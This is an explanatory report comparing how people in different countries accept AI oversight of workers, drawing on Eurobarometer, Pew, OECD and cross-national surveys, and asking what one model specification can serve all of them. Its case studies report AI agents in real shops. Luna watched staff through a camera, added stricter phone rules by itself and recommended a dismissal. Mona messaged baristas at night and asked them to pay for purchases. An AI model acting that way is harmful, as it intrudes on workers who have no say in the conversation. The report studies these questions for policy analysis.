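# National differences in accepting AI oversight of workers, and whether one model specification can serve every country

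## How AI models come to oversee workers, and what a model specification decides

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do some or all of a manager's work, which includes telling workers what to do, recording what they do, and judging or rewarding the results. Shift-planning software and electronic time clocks did parts of this long before chatbots. Such software is increasingly built on general AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, which their developers train once and sell in most of the world. The developer usually also writes a model specification, a document that describes how the model should behave. Countries differ sharply, in public opinion and in law, on how much software may oversee workers, so a single specification has to meet many different expectations.

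Acceptance of AI oversight is different from adoption. Acceptance is what people say they approve of or would tolerate, as measured in surveys and experiments. Adoption is whether employers use a tool. Either can occur without the other, as when an employer adopts a tool that its workers detest.

### Direction, monitoring and evaluation

In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, published the results of a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* sorts 15 uses of algorithmic management software under three functions.

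- Direction, which the OECD calls instruction, includes allocating work schedules, assigning clients to workers and giving task instructions.
- Monitoring includes recording work speed, tracking location, and following the content or tone of conversations, calls and emails.
- Evaluation includes setting targets, rewarding good performance and sanctioning poor performance.

The definition is wide enough to include software that only collects data about workers and never processes it, as well as software that doesn't use AI. This helps explain why the OECD found that 90% of American managers and 40% of Japanese managers worked at firms with at least one such tool. The OECD points out that a law on AI, such as the European Union's AI Act, therefore applies to only some of these tools.

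One function can also turn into another. A firm that stores its workers' chat messages is monitoring them. If it then scores each worker on those messages and attaches consequences to the scores, it is also evaluating them, without collecting anything new.

### Three ways a general model enters

A general-purpose model can write the monitoring tool or the policy behind it, score workers' data when a manager asks, or act as the manager and give orders.

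A model's part in overseeing workers is least visible when it only writes the tool. A manager might ask for a script that logs how long each support agent spends on a call, or for a handbook clause about phones at the till. Once the model has written the script, it may run for years with no AI in it. The model can suggest that the firm tell its staff about the log, or delete the data after a month, only during the conversation in which it writes the script. The firm can also copy the script from an office in Ohio to one in Osaka without going back to the model.

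A manager can have an AI model judge workers by pasting in sales figures, call transcripts or a month of messages and asking for scores or who is doing badly. This takes only an ordinary chatbot subscription, not dedicated management software. Gilman (2025), writing in Fortune, raised the prospect of managers asking AI whether they should fire someone, and an expert in the article urged firms to provide training and clear guidelines or risk unfair decisions. It is hard to say how common this practice is. The OECD asked managers which tools their firms provide, which can easily miss managers who use a chatbot on their own.

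The third way, the model as manager, has a well-documented case from 2026. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents (models that act through tools such as email and payment cards) in real businesses, leased a shop in the city and put an agent named Luna in charge. According to NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?*, the lab initially instructed Luna to hire someone to run the shop day to day, decide what to sell, and order stock. The founders capped Luna's spending at about $100,000, and their team still approved significant purchases. Luna wrote the job ads, interviewed around 20 applicants, and hired two people.

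Luna went on to perform all three functions on the OECD's list. It gave directions over Slack, a workplace chat service. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* quotes a message asking staff to photograph the shop "whenever there's a natural moment". Luna also monitored staff through still images from a security camera. NBC News reported that it saw an employee using a phone during a quiet hour and then added stricter phone rules to the staff handbook. Lukas Petersson, one of the lab's founders, said this felt "dystopian". Felix Johnson, one of the two employees, was calmer, saying "it's not that bad, at least not yet".

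The evaluation took place in August 2026. Luna's handbook provided for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and allowed dismissal if the lateness continued. One worker was late to 17 of 23 shifts. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the agent let this pass for weeks because the handbook had dropped out of its memory. Andon Labs then prompted Luna to search its memory for the guidelines and consider whether the employee was the right fit, and Luna recommended dismissal. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The lab was the worker's legal employer throughout, with guaranteed pay.

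In *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, Perrigo (2026) presented the episode as an early glimpse of life under an AI boss. The glimpse is narrow because it covers a single dismissal at a company whose business is to find out how agents fail. Luna recommended the dismissal only after people had steered it towards the question, and Petersson thought a human manager would have acted much sooner. Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other models and concluded that the most advanced would have reached the same decision, while weaker ones would have been more hesitant. Press accounts disagree about which model was used. NBC News in April and The Next Web in August named Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star named Claude Opus 4.8, so either the lab upgraded the agent in between or somebody made a mistake.

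The case shows that a general model, given a few lines of instruction and some ordinary office tools, can already do every part of a shop manager's job that involves staff, though not very well. Responsibility was easy to assign in San Francisco because Andon Labs was answerable for every decision, but it may be harder to assign elsewhere. In the OECD survey, the most common concern among managers who use algorithmic management was unclear accountability for a wrong decision, cited by 28%.

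### What a model specification decides

Luna's initial instructions, as far as the press accounts describe them, did not cover phones or cameras, so the agent filled the gap from its training. A model specification is a written statement of how the model should behave, which the developer uses in training and often publishes. With it, the developer tries to settle in advance how the model will fill such gaps.

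OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. It announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged it similar to the previous version in philosophy and in practice. Anthropic's equivalent is a "constitution" for Claude.

Both documents describe how the developer intends its models to behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explained that it usually aims at behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models currently do, and that training can fall short of the text or teach something that conflicts with it. Anthropic likewise acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match its constitution. Readers therefore have to test a model to learn whether it follows its specification. A specification also covers only the model. Separate usage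 policies tell customers what they may do with the product, so a developer can forbid a use that its model would still carry out on request.

A model can receive instructions from the company that trains it (the developer), the business that deploys it (the operator) and the person typing (the user). The operator may be, for example, a vendor of personnel software or the employer itself. OpenAI calls the operator the "developer", but here that word means the company that trains the model. The operator writes standing instructions, which the model receives before each conversation and the user usually never sees. They might read: "You help the managers of this company with personnel questions. Keep answers short." When instructions conflict, the developer's firm limits generally come first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's.

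A default is what the model does when nobody with authority has told it otherwise. Suppose a model asked to draft a warning letter adds a line advising the manager to hear the employee's side first. Adding that line is a default if the operator can switch it off. A floor is a limit that no operator can lift and that holds in every country. OpenAI describes its own document as a small set of rules that nobody outside the company can override, alongside a larger set of defaults. Defaults will determine most of what a model does in an office, because few operators think to write instructions about matters such as what time a model may message staff.

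In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an AI agent that runs on Google's Gemini. AP (2026) reported Mona's basic instructions: try to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the operational details and ask for new tools if necessary. None of the reported instructions covered working hours. Mona often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which AP called "a workplace no-no in Sweden". This need not have come from anything in Gemini's training about labour relations, since an agent that operates around the clock will message staff whenever it has something to tell them.

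One of the baristas, Kajetan Grzelczak, gave reporters two different accounts of working for Mona. *Would you take orders from a chatbot?* (Farrant, 2026) quotes him calling Mona "surprisingly a good boss" that leaves him free to voice opinions and add items to the menu, and comparing the job favourably with other cafés he had worked in. In Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* he complained that Mona does not respect his right to disconnect from work, sends messages at all hours of the night, loses track of his holiday requests and regularly asks him to pay for purchases out of his own pocket. The accounts are compatible because he accepts an AI manager but objects to particular things it does. A survey with one general question about AI bosses would miss this distinction.

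The lab could have dealt with the night messages by adding one sentence to its standing instructions. If that sentence had applied only to staff in Sweden, it would have been a country rule, which is an instruction that changes the model's behaviour only for workers in a named jurisdiction (the country, state or union of countries whose law governs them). A developer could write the same rule into the specification, where it would apply to every operator with staff in Sweden, including those that had never considered the issue.

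### The worker's place in the conversation

The worker usually has no place in this order of authority. Anthropic calls the parties whose instructions Claude is meant to act on "principals", and lists itself, operators and end users. An employee whose messages a manager has pasted into a chat is none of these. His messages are treated as data, and he takes no part in the conversation. He did not choose which month of messages the manager would paste, and he cannot add that he spent half of that month covering for a sick colleague.

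OpenAI notes that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside that interaction. The firm may have negotiated the whole oversight scheme with its staff representatives, or it may be hiding the scheme from them, and the manager's request could read the same in either case.

When the model is the manager, workers write to it directly, as the staff in San Francisco and Stockholm do. The operator still decides how much a worker's message counts, and whether the agent must act on a request for a day off or simply read it. A developer can train a model to give weight to the interests of people who have no power to instruct it. For a worker who is not in the conversation, this training is the only protection the model itself can offer. Other protections, such as labour law, a union or a conscientious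 manager, come from outside the model.

### One request, four countries

A firm with staff in Germany, Poland, the United States and Japan might connect a general model to its workplace chat system. A manager could then ask the model to score every employee's messages each week and list the lowest-scoring tenth, who would receive dismissal warnings. In this case, the firm is the operator, the manager is the user, and the employees are not party to the conversation. The request combines two of the OECD's 15 uses: monitoring the content or tone of conversations and sanctioning poor performance.

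Some features of the request are the same in all four countries. The cut-off is relative, so a firm with 400 employees gets 40 names every week, however well everyone works. The manager has not explained what a good message is, so the model must choose its own standard, such as courtesy, speed or the number of problems solved. The staff presumably write in several languages, and if the model marks messages in one of them slightly more harshly, the 40 names will cluster in one country, even if nobody intended it. A person signs the warnings, but the manager may well have read none of the messages.

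The model could do as the manager asks or refuse. It could also offer something narrower, such as a summary of each team's workload without names, or first ask where the employees work and whether they know about the scoring. It could do any of these for the whole staff or only for employees in some countries. A developer that trains one model on one specification has to decide whether the German, Polish, American and Japanese employees should all get the same treatment. If not, it has to decide what justifies the difference, such as the law in each country or what people there say they accept.

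## What people in different countries say they accept

A firm can fairly easily find out what Germans and Poles think of software that monitors workers, because interviewers asked both the same questions in spring 2024. American pollsters have also asked about it, but in different words. There appears to be no comparable figure for Japan or for most of the world outside the European Union.

### The 2024 Eurobarometer

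The best evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (Special Eurobarometer 554, 2024), a European Commission survey. The polling company Verian interviewed 26,415 people across the 27 EU member states between 25 April and 22 May 2024, an average of just under 1,000 per country. It selected people at random and interviewed them in their own language, mostly at home, with some video interviews in five countries.

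Interviewers first told respondents that digital technologies "use data and computing to help people do their work more efficiently" and range from laptops to project management tools. They also defined AI, mentioning that workplaces can use it to monitor and evaluate workers. Respondents then rated how positively or negatively they perceived "the use of digital technologies, including Artificial Intelligence, in the workplace" for each of eight activities. They could answer "very" or "somewhat" positively or negatively. Interviewers recorded "don't know" only when a respondent volunteered it.

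The question is about software in general, much like the OECD's definition of algorithmic management. One respondent may have been thinking of an electronic time clock and another of a chatbot that reads staff emails.

The table adds the two positive answers together and the two negative ones, and shows the countries at either end.

| Use of digital technologies, including AI | EU positive | EU negative | Most positive | Least positive |
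|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving workers' safety and security | 67% | 25% | Finland 85%, Sweden 82% | Romania 50%, Croatia 58% |
| Allocating tasks or managing schedules and shifts | 49% | 44% | Malta 73%, Finland 64% | France 35%, Croatia and Portugal 41% |
| Collecting, processing and storing workers' personal data | 44% | 49% | Malta 67%, Netherlands 58% | France 24%, Greece 28% |
| Gathering additional information on job applicants | 43% | 50% | Sweden 68%, Malta 65% | France 27%, Lithuania and Slovenia 37% |
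| Selecting job applicants | 36% | 57% | Malta 52%, Cyprus and Sweden 45% | France 25%, Finland 29% |
| Assessing workers' performance | 36% | 57% | Malta 64%, Cyprus 53% | Germany 23%, Netherlands 25% |
| Monitoring workers | 31% | 63% | Malta 63%, Poland 50% | Germany 14%, Sweden 17% |
| Automatically firing workers | 16% | 78% | Poland 33%, Romania 28% | Denmark 2%, Sweden 3% |

Europeans were more willing to let software direct workers than to let it evaluate or monitor them. 17% felt very negatively about software that allocates tasks or sets shifts, compared with 28% for monitoring and 54% for automatic firing. The word "automatically" probably affected the last figure, since it suggests that nobody reviews the decision. The questionnaire had no item on dismissals that software recommends and people carry out, as happened at Luna's shop in San Francisco.

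Most Maltese respondents approve of monitoring, while majorities in 20 other countries disapprove, so no single rule on monitoring could satisfy the majority everywhere. But more than six in ten respondents in every member state disapprove of automatic firing, even though approval is much higher in Poland (33%) than in Denmark (2%).

In the Netherlands, 58% were positive about employers using digital technology to collect, process and store workers' personal data, one of the highest shares in the EU, but only 25% were positive about using it to assess performance. Most of those who approved of the first use did not approve of the second, though a firm that stores workers' data can easily use it to score them.

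The larger gaps are too big to be due to chance. With 1,000 interviews, the margin of error is about three points for a result near 50% and about two for one near 15%, so Germany and Poland are still far apart on monitoring. Sweden (17%), Denmark (19%) and France (19%) are too close together to rank. Eurobarometer usually interviews only about 500 people in the smallest countries, which raises the margin for Malta to a little over four points, still well below its 13-point lead over Poland.

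Translation effects are harder to rule out. The questionnaire had to express "monitoring" in more than twenty languages, and the usual German word, *Überwachung*, also means surveillance. If interviewers used it, some of the German disapproval may be a reaction to the word.

The survey sampled citizens of EU states aged 15 and over, not just workers. It therefore included pensioners and schoolchildren but left out non-EU citizens working in the EU, such as Ukrainians employed in Polish warehouses. People with jobs were more positive than people without jobs about all eight uses. For gathering information about applicants, the figures were 47% and 38%. Younger people were also more positive. Of those aged 15 to 24, 62% approved of software that allocates tasks or sets shifts, compared with 40% of those aged 55 and over. EU workers are therefore probably somewhat more accepting than the national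 figures suggest, though not by enough to bring Germany close to Poland.

### Approval of AI in general

Approval of AI at work is a poor predictor of whether people accept oversight by it. In Denmark, 86% took a positive view of robots and AI in the workplace, the highest share in the EU, but only 19% took a positive view of monitoring. In France, 19% also viewed monitoring positively, though only 53% viewed workplace robots and AI positively. In Sweden, 79% were positive about robots and AI at work and 17% about monitoring.

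The wording explains part of this. The general question was about "robots and Artificial Intelligence", and the interviewer's examples of robots were machines that operate alongside a surgeon and automatic supermarket tills. A Dane can be happy with both and still not want software to monitor her keystrokes at work.

Countries also differ in how sharply people distinguish one use from another. In Sweden, 82% approved of safety uses, 68% of finding out more about job applicants, 45% of choosing between applicants, 17% of monitoring and 3% of automatic firing. In Romania, approval of safety uses was the lowest in the EU at 50%, and approval of monitoring was almost as high, at 47%. Romanians were less likely than Swedes to approve of the most popular use, but much more likely to approve of the uses that Swedes reject. If the eight items were combined into one acceptance score per country, Sweden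 could rank above or below Romania depending on which items were counted.

Countries where more people think machines decide well are not always more accepting of automatic firing. In Finland, 32% agreed that robots and AI can be used to make accurate decisions at work, the lowest share in the EU, and 4% approved of automatic firing. In Poland, the figures were 70% and 33%. But in Romania, where 43% agreed about accuracy, among the lowest shares in the EU, 28% approved of automatic firing, the second-highest share.

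The European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence*, a press release from 13 February 2025, nevertheless took its headline from the general question. It led with the positive overall views and omitted the figures on monitoring, assessment and firing. It also reported that a majority "supports using robots and AI to make decisions at work", but the 53% in question had agreed that robots and AI *can* be used to make accurate decisions there. People can believe that a machine would make accurate decisions without wanting it to make them, and only 36% were positive about using digital technology to assess performance. A developer that relied on the press release would conclude nearly the opposite of what Europeans think about AI managers.

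### Support for limits on monitoring

Respondents also rated how important five possible rules would be "in addressing risks and maximizing the benefits" of digital technologies at work. One of the rules, limiting the automated monitoring of employees, was important to 72%. The share was highest in Sweden (86%), Luxembourg (84%) and Austria (81%), and lowest in Portugal (59%), Croatia (61%) and Romania (61%). It was at least 70% in 18 countries.

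Countries differ less on whether it is important to limit monitoring than on whether they approve of it. Sweden and Portugal are 27 points apart on limits, while Malta and Germany are 49 points apart on approval. Some people approve of monitoring and also want it limited. In Romania, 47% approved of monitoring and 61% thought it important to limit it. Those figures total 108%, so at least 8% of Romanian respondents must have given both answers, and the overlap may be much larger. In Poland, half the respondents approved of monitoring, but only 29% said that limits would not be important.

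Weak support for rules does not always mean enthusiasm for the technology. The Portuguese were the least likely in the EU to call limits on monitoring important, but they and the Greeks were also the least positive about robots and AI at work, at 48%.

The other four rules drew similar majorities:

- protecting workers' privacy, 82%
- involving workers and their representatives in the design and adoption of new technologies, 77%
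- more transparency when digital technologies handle personnel decisions, 75%
- prohibiting fully automated decisions, 74%, with a range from 61% in Portugal to 85% in Austria and Luxembourg.

Questions like these are easy to agree with. The wording mentions risks and benefits but no trade-offs, and it does not say how strict a limit would be. A respondent who says limits are important might want to restrict only cameras in changing rooms, or all tracking. A majority in every member state wants some limit on automated monitoring, but the answers do not show where people would set it.

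### European surveys since 2024

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have repeated the eight questions. A newer Eurobarometer on algorithmic management, published on 14 October 2026, covered companies instead of the public. According to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), 42% of the small and mid-sized firms in the survey already used AI or algorithmic management, and 49% of companies did not trust such systems for decisions about staff. These answers cannot stand in for those of the people who would be monitored, and a firm may distrust a tool for a different reason than a worker would, such as its expensive mistakes.

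Another special Eurobarometer, on the EU's digital policy, surveyed people in February and March 2026. HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* reports that 51% of respondents thought the EU protects their digital rights well, up from 44% the year before. The question measures confidence in public protection rather than acceptance, since someone can feel well protected because the law keeps employers from doing things she would never accept.

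Several other large surveys measure what workers experience rather than what they accept. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), from the EU agency for working conditions, uses a 2024 survey to measure how many employees work under programs that monitor performance, allocate tasks or schedule work. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) also covers use, and notes that monitoring and management technologies can increase stress.

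*Computer in command* (Jensen and Nørgaard, 2024) surveyed more than 6,000 union members in Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. In sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing, 76% of workers reported at least one form of algorithmic management. Those workers reported less autonomy, more stress and more worry about losing their jobs. The effects were weaker, and in some Norwegian workplaces absent, where employees had influence and management was open about its decisions. The sample leaves out non-members, and the study compares workers at one point in time, so it cannot show that influence itself prevents the harm. It does suggest that the phrase "monitoring workers" gives people too little detail to form a settled opinion. A Danish respondent who rejected monitoring in the Eurobarometer might tolerate a system that her union had helped to design.

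Some people may not know that the question concerns them. Only 49% of employees in the Eurobarometer survey said their employer had told them about the digital technologies it used to manage activities at work, and a third did not know how their employer used these technologies.

### The United States

The newest American figure comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Interviewers asked 1,397 adults by telephone between 19 and 23 March 2026 whether they would be willing to have a job where "your direct supervisor was an AI program" that assigned their tasks and set their schedule. 15% were willing and 80% were not, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Party made little difference, with 78% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats unwilling. Among workers, 88% of white-collar and 81% of blue-collar respondents were unwilling. People in households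 earning under $50,000 a year were the most willing group in the poll, at 20%.

This 15% is not comparable with the 49% of Europeans who approve of software that allocates tasks or manages schedules. The software does the same work in both questions, but Americans were asked about a program replacing the manager in their own job, while the European question did not mention removing the human manager. An American who would refuse to work for Luna may not object to a shift-planning app.

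Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* matches the European items better, but its data are older, collected only weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Pew surveyed 11,004 American adults between 12 and 18 December 2022, according to International Business Times' *US Employees Concerned Over Use Of AI In Hiring, Evaluating Performance*. Respondents could favour or oppose employers' use of AI for six kinds of monitoring, or say they were not sure.

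Most respondents opposed tracking workers' movements (61%), logging when office staff are at their desks (56%) and recording exactly what people do on their work computers (51%). Fewer (39%) opposed using AI to evaluate how well people do their jobs. Respondents were almost evenly divided on analysing how shop workers deal with customers, with 34% in favour and 37% against. Monitoring how employees drive on work trips was the only use with more supporters (43%) than opponents (34%). Opposition thus varied by 27 points within one country depending on what the employer watches, but the European questionnaire covers all these uses with the single item "monitoring workers".

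Many Americans saw both risks and benefits in AI oversight of workers. About eight in ten thought workers would feel inappropriately watched, and 66% expected employers to misuse the information. Yet among the 74% who considered racial or ethnic bias a problem in performance evaluations, 46% thought AI would improve matters and only 13% thought it would make them worse. Someone who has had a prejudiced manager may reasonably prefer a program, though learning how it was trained could change her mind.

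The closest comparison between the two continents concerns dismissal. Pew found 14% of Americans in favour of using information that AI has collected and analysed to decide whether to fire someone, 55% opposed and 29% unsure. Eurobarometer found 16% of EU respondents in favour of automatic firing and 78% opposed. These figures are hard to compare directly because Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and Eurobarometer did not. Among people who gave an opinion, 20% of Americans and 17% of Europeans were in favour. This calculation assumes that the unsure would have split like everyone else, and it ignores a difference in wording, since Pew's question leaves room for a manager to make the final decision. Even so, the surveys show little sign of a transatlantic divide over dismissal, and the gap between Denmark and Poland is far wider.

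In the EU survey, people with jobs were more positive than others about every use, while in the US survey, paid workers were more opposed to every kind of monitoring. For example, 68% of full-time US workers opposed tracking movements, compared with 54% of people who were not working. Figures for all adults may therefore understate what workers accept in the EU and overstate it in the United States. The reason for this difference is unclear, but the surveys asked different questions, which may partly explain it.

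Opinion can also change quickly. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. If views of AI supervision have shifted the same way, Pew's 2022 figures now overstate acceptance, and the European figures from 2024 may too.

### Asia, Africa and Latin America

A study by the University of Queensland and KPMG Australia comes closest to a worldwide comparison. It covered more than 17,000 people in 17 countries, including Brazil, India, China, Japan and South Africa. Public Spectrum reports that Australians were among the least comfortable with AI at work, particularly when employers use it to monitor, evaluate or recruit people. They still preferred some AI involvement in managers' decisions to a human deciding alone, provided that people kept control. These results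 don't show whether Australia would rank between, say, France and Poland in a survey of positive views, because feeling comfortable with a use of AI differs from viewing it positively.

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) extended this line of research to 47 countries. Its chapters on employees cover how they use AI and how it affects their work, but none is about employers monitoring or evaluating them, so the report is of little help here.

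*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports on an 11-country survey from spring 2024. Around 60% of South Koreans and Italians wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, compared with more than 80% of people in the United Kingdom. Support for strict rules on AI at work was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and much lower when new jobs accompanied the losses. These are attitudes to losing a job to AI, and people may feel quite differently about keeping their job under an AI supervisor. A 20-country study covered AI managers, but it measured fear rather than acceptance.

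There seem to be no comparable figures for any country in Asia, Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. The missing countries include India and the Philippines, whose large call-centre industries are an obvious market for software that scores conversations. The member states that Eurobarometer covers have between 5% and 6% of the world's people. It would be risky for a developer to estimate the missing figures from a country's general enthusiasm for AI, as measured by international surveys of trust, because Denmark shows that such estimates can be badly wrong.

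The firm's only evidence about its staff in Japan is the OECD's survey of managers, which measures adoption rather than workers' acceptance. The low Japanese figure could mean that workers there would object to such tools, or that few employers have tried them.

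## Why acceptance differs, and how much of the difference is national

One large comparison does include Japan, along with 19 other countries such as the United States, Germany, India and Nigeria. It measures how afraid people are of AI taking over six occupations, including manager. Low fear is not the same as acceptance, but this seems to be the only study in which people in so many countries answered the same question about AI managers.

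### Fear of AI in 20 countries

*Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 500 people per country, matched to the national population by age and gender. Respondents rated, from 0 to 100, how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good manager should be. They did the same for doctors, judges, care workers, religious workers and journalists. They then watched a one-minute video about AI, which used Siri and self-driving cars as examples, and rated how far AI "at its full potential" could have the same eight traits. Finally, they rated how afraid they were of AI in each occupation.

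*American Psychologist* received the paper in March 2024, so the respondents answered no later than that month and could not have heard of Luna.

Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at more than 64 points, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at less than 53. The Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* places Germany in between. These averages combine all six occupations, and a ranking for managers alone could differ. Countries varied less in which occupations they feared AI taking on. AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20 countries, and AI journalists the least or second least feared in 17.

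### How much of the difference is national

To test whether chance could explain the gaps between countries, Dong and colleagues created 20 artificial countries, each made up of 500 answers drawn at random from the whole pool. The averages of the artificial countries had a variance (the typical squared distance from their mean) of between 1.0 and 4.2, depending on the occupation. For the real countries, the variance was between 13.2 and 37.1, so national differences in fear exist.

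They are small, however, beside the differences between people. The paper does not give nationality's share of the total, but its variances allow an estimate:

1. The variance of an average of 500 random answers is the variance of individual answers divided by 500.
2. The artificial countries' averages had a variance of around 2, so individual answers have a variance of around 2 × 500 = 1,000. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 32 points on the 100-point scale.
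3. The averages of the real countries also contain chance variation of around 2. Subtracting it leaves between 11 and 35 for nationality.
4. Dividing by 1,000 gives a national share of between 1.1% and 3.5%.

By this calculation, nationality accounts for roughly 1% to 3.5% of the variation in how afraid people say they are of AI in a given occupation.

The second step is the least certain, because 2 is only a rough middle value. With 1.0 or 4.2 instead, the national share could be as low as 0.4% or as high as 7%. But an individual variance of 1,000 is plausible for this scale, since answers spread evenly from 0 to 100 would have a variance of about 830, and the highest possible variance is 2,500. The national variances also fit the published ranking. At least 11 points separate the third-highest country from the third-lowest, and in a bell-shaped distribution of 20 countries that gap implies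 a variance of about 24, near the middle of the published range. The individual answers are public and would give an exact figure.

Some of the variation between individuals is noise, since the same respondent might answer 60 today and 45 next week. If half of that variation were noise, differences between countries would account for about twice as large a share of the variation in people's settled opinions, but still well under a tenth.

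With a national share this small, responses from different countries overlap a lot. In a random pair of one American and one Japanese respondent, the American would be more fearful only about 60% of the time.

More specific questions can divide countries more sharply. In the 2024 Eurobarometer, 14% of Germans and 50% of Poles took a positive view of software that monitors workers. In a group with equal numbers of both, nationality would account for about 15% of the variation in answers. These two countries are unusually far apart, so the share for the EU as a whole is probably lower. Even with a gap this large, a worker's country is poor evidence of that worker's own view, though it is fairly good evidence of the majority view there. A model that treated every Polish worker as approving of monitoring would be wrong half the time.

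### The traits people want in a manager

Dong and colleagues proposed that people fear AI in an occupation when they think it lacks the traits the work requires. To test this, they counted matches, meaning traits on which a respondent thinks AI could reach the level the work requires. If she thinks a good manager should score 80 for fairness, fairness is a match only if she thinks AI could score at least 80. Each respondent has between 0 and 8 matches for each occupation.

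People who saw more matches were less afraid, but only by about one point per trait. Someone who thought AI could meet all eight requirements would be about eight points less afraid than someone who thought it could meet none. The match score explained 0.4% of the variance in individual answers.

When the researchers averaged the answers for each occupation in each country, the same score explained 40% of the variance. Averaging over 500 people cancels out most individual differences, so a weak tendency that many people share becomes much easier to see. The 40% applies to variation between these averages, so it doesn't mean that a developer could predict 40% of how individual workers will react.

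The 40% figure describes variation among 120 averages, one for each of six occupations in 20 countries. These averages differ by occupation as well as by country, so the figure does not mean that the model explains 40% of the difference between, say, the United States and Japan. Once the researchers allowed each occupation its own general level of fear, the share fell to 15%. Their model also gives each country its own starting level, so it mainly explains why people in one country fear an AI judge more than an AI journalist. The expected relationship did not appear in China, Japan and Turkey, the three least fearful countries. The researchers point out that a few exceptions among 20 countries could be expected by chance, but the low Japanese figure remains unexplained.

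How highly people in a country rated AI's potential did not, on its own, predict how much they feared it. A vendor that convinces workers that its software is competent and fair may therefore gain little if they also expect more of a manager than of a program.

### Culture

Dong and colleagues looked for country characteristics that might explain national differences in fear of AI, but found none that correlated significantly with it in any of the six occupations. They tested national wealth, the rule of law, religiosity, the strictness of social norms, how easily people form new relationships, an index of AI development, and five of the cultural dimensions devised by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, including individualism and power distance (how far people accept unequal power). The Max Planck Society suggests that historical experience with technology, media narratives and AI policies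 shape attitudes, but the study did not measure the first two.

With only 20 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so a cultural index could account for almost a fifth of the variation between countries without being significant. The result rules out a strong link with any one index, but not a modest one. It gives a developer no grounds for setting a model's behaviour from a country's power distance score.

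Grouping countries into broad cultural regions is no better. *Employees' Justice Perceptions and Trust in AI Systems for Performance Evaluation* (Nguyen and Connolly, 2025) compared 140 people from six "Eastern" countries with 151 from twelve "Western" ones. Nguyen and Connolly found that men and women came to trust AI evaluation in different ways in the Eastern group but not in the Western one. But they recruited mainly through social media and personal contacts, and more than nine in ten participants had been to college. The Eastern group also combined India and China, which were at opposite ends of the 20-country ranking for fear.

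Experiments can isolate the effect of AI better than surveys, because researchers can describe the same procedure with and without it. *The Impact of AI Usage in HRM on Interpersonal Justice* reports such an experiment on hiring in India and Germany. Participants in both countries saw the use of AI as innovative, and the effect was stronger in Germany. Yet Germans were the least positive in the EU about software that monitors workers. A German applicant may well think a firm is modern for using AI to choose its staff, but object if software reads her messages once she works there.

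Some of the apparent cultural difference may come from how people answer surveys. People in some countries tend to choose the ends of a scale, while people in others prefer the middle. A preference for the middle pulls a country's average towards 50 whatever its people feel, so it could hide their worry. Dong and colleagues reported the raw scores but noted that other researchers could convert them into ranks, which would remove much of the problem. The finding that people fear AI judges more than AI journalists is more reliable than the ranking of countries because it compares answers from the same people.

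Asking local staff what their compatriots would accept is unreliable. The researchers also asked respondents to estimate how afraid most people in their country were. Respondents relied heavily on their own feelings and guessed somewhat higher, and the share who overestimated the national average ranged from 51% in China to 64% in Nigeria. In South Korea and the United Kingdom, half the respondents could earn a bonus for an accurate guess, but the bonus did not significantly improve their estimates.

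### Adoption and fear

Adoption is much easier to measure than acceptance, but the OECD survey of managers in six countries shows why it is a poor substitute. The table lists the survey's adoption figures beside the fear scores from the 20-country study.

| | Any tool | Direction | Monitoring | Evaluation | Average fear of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% | above 64, among the three highest |
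| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% | moderate in Germany |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% | below 53, among the three lowest |

Public comfort with AI does not explain where employers adopt these tools, since they are most common in the United States, where people fear AI most, and less common in Japan, where people are more comfortable with it. The "any tool" column understates the gap, because it counts a firm with one electronic time recorder the same as a firm with all 15 tools. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, 76% of American managers said their firms provided at least ten of the 15. European firms most often provided between three and five, and Japanese firms that had any usually provided only one.

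The mismatch is just as clear in Europe. In Germany, 64% of managers worked at firms with monitoring tools, but only 14% of the public viewed such monitoring positively. In France, the figures were 71% and 19%. Monitoring tools were almost twice as common as evaluation tools across the four European countries, but people in the EU as a whole were slightly less positive about monitoring than about performance assessment.

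Workers' objections can still influence what employers buy. The OECD asked managers at firms without any of these tools why they had none. High cost was the leading reason in every country. Staff resistance came second in Japan and all four European countries, and a lack of skills came second in the United States. The American answers come from the one firm in ten that had no tools, so they are weak evidence of how most American workers reacted.

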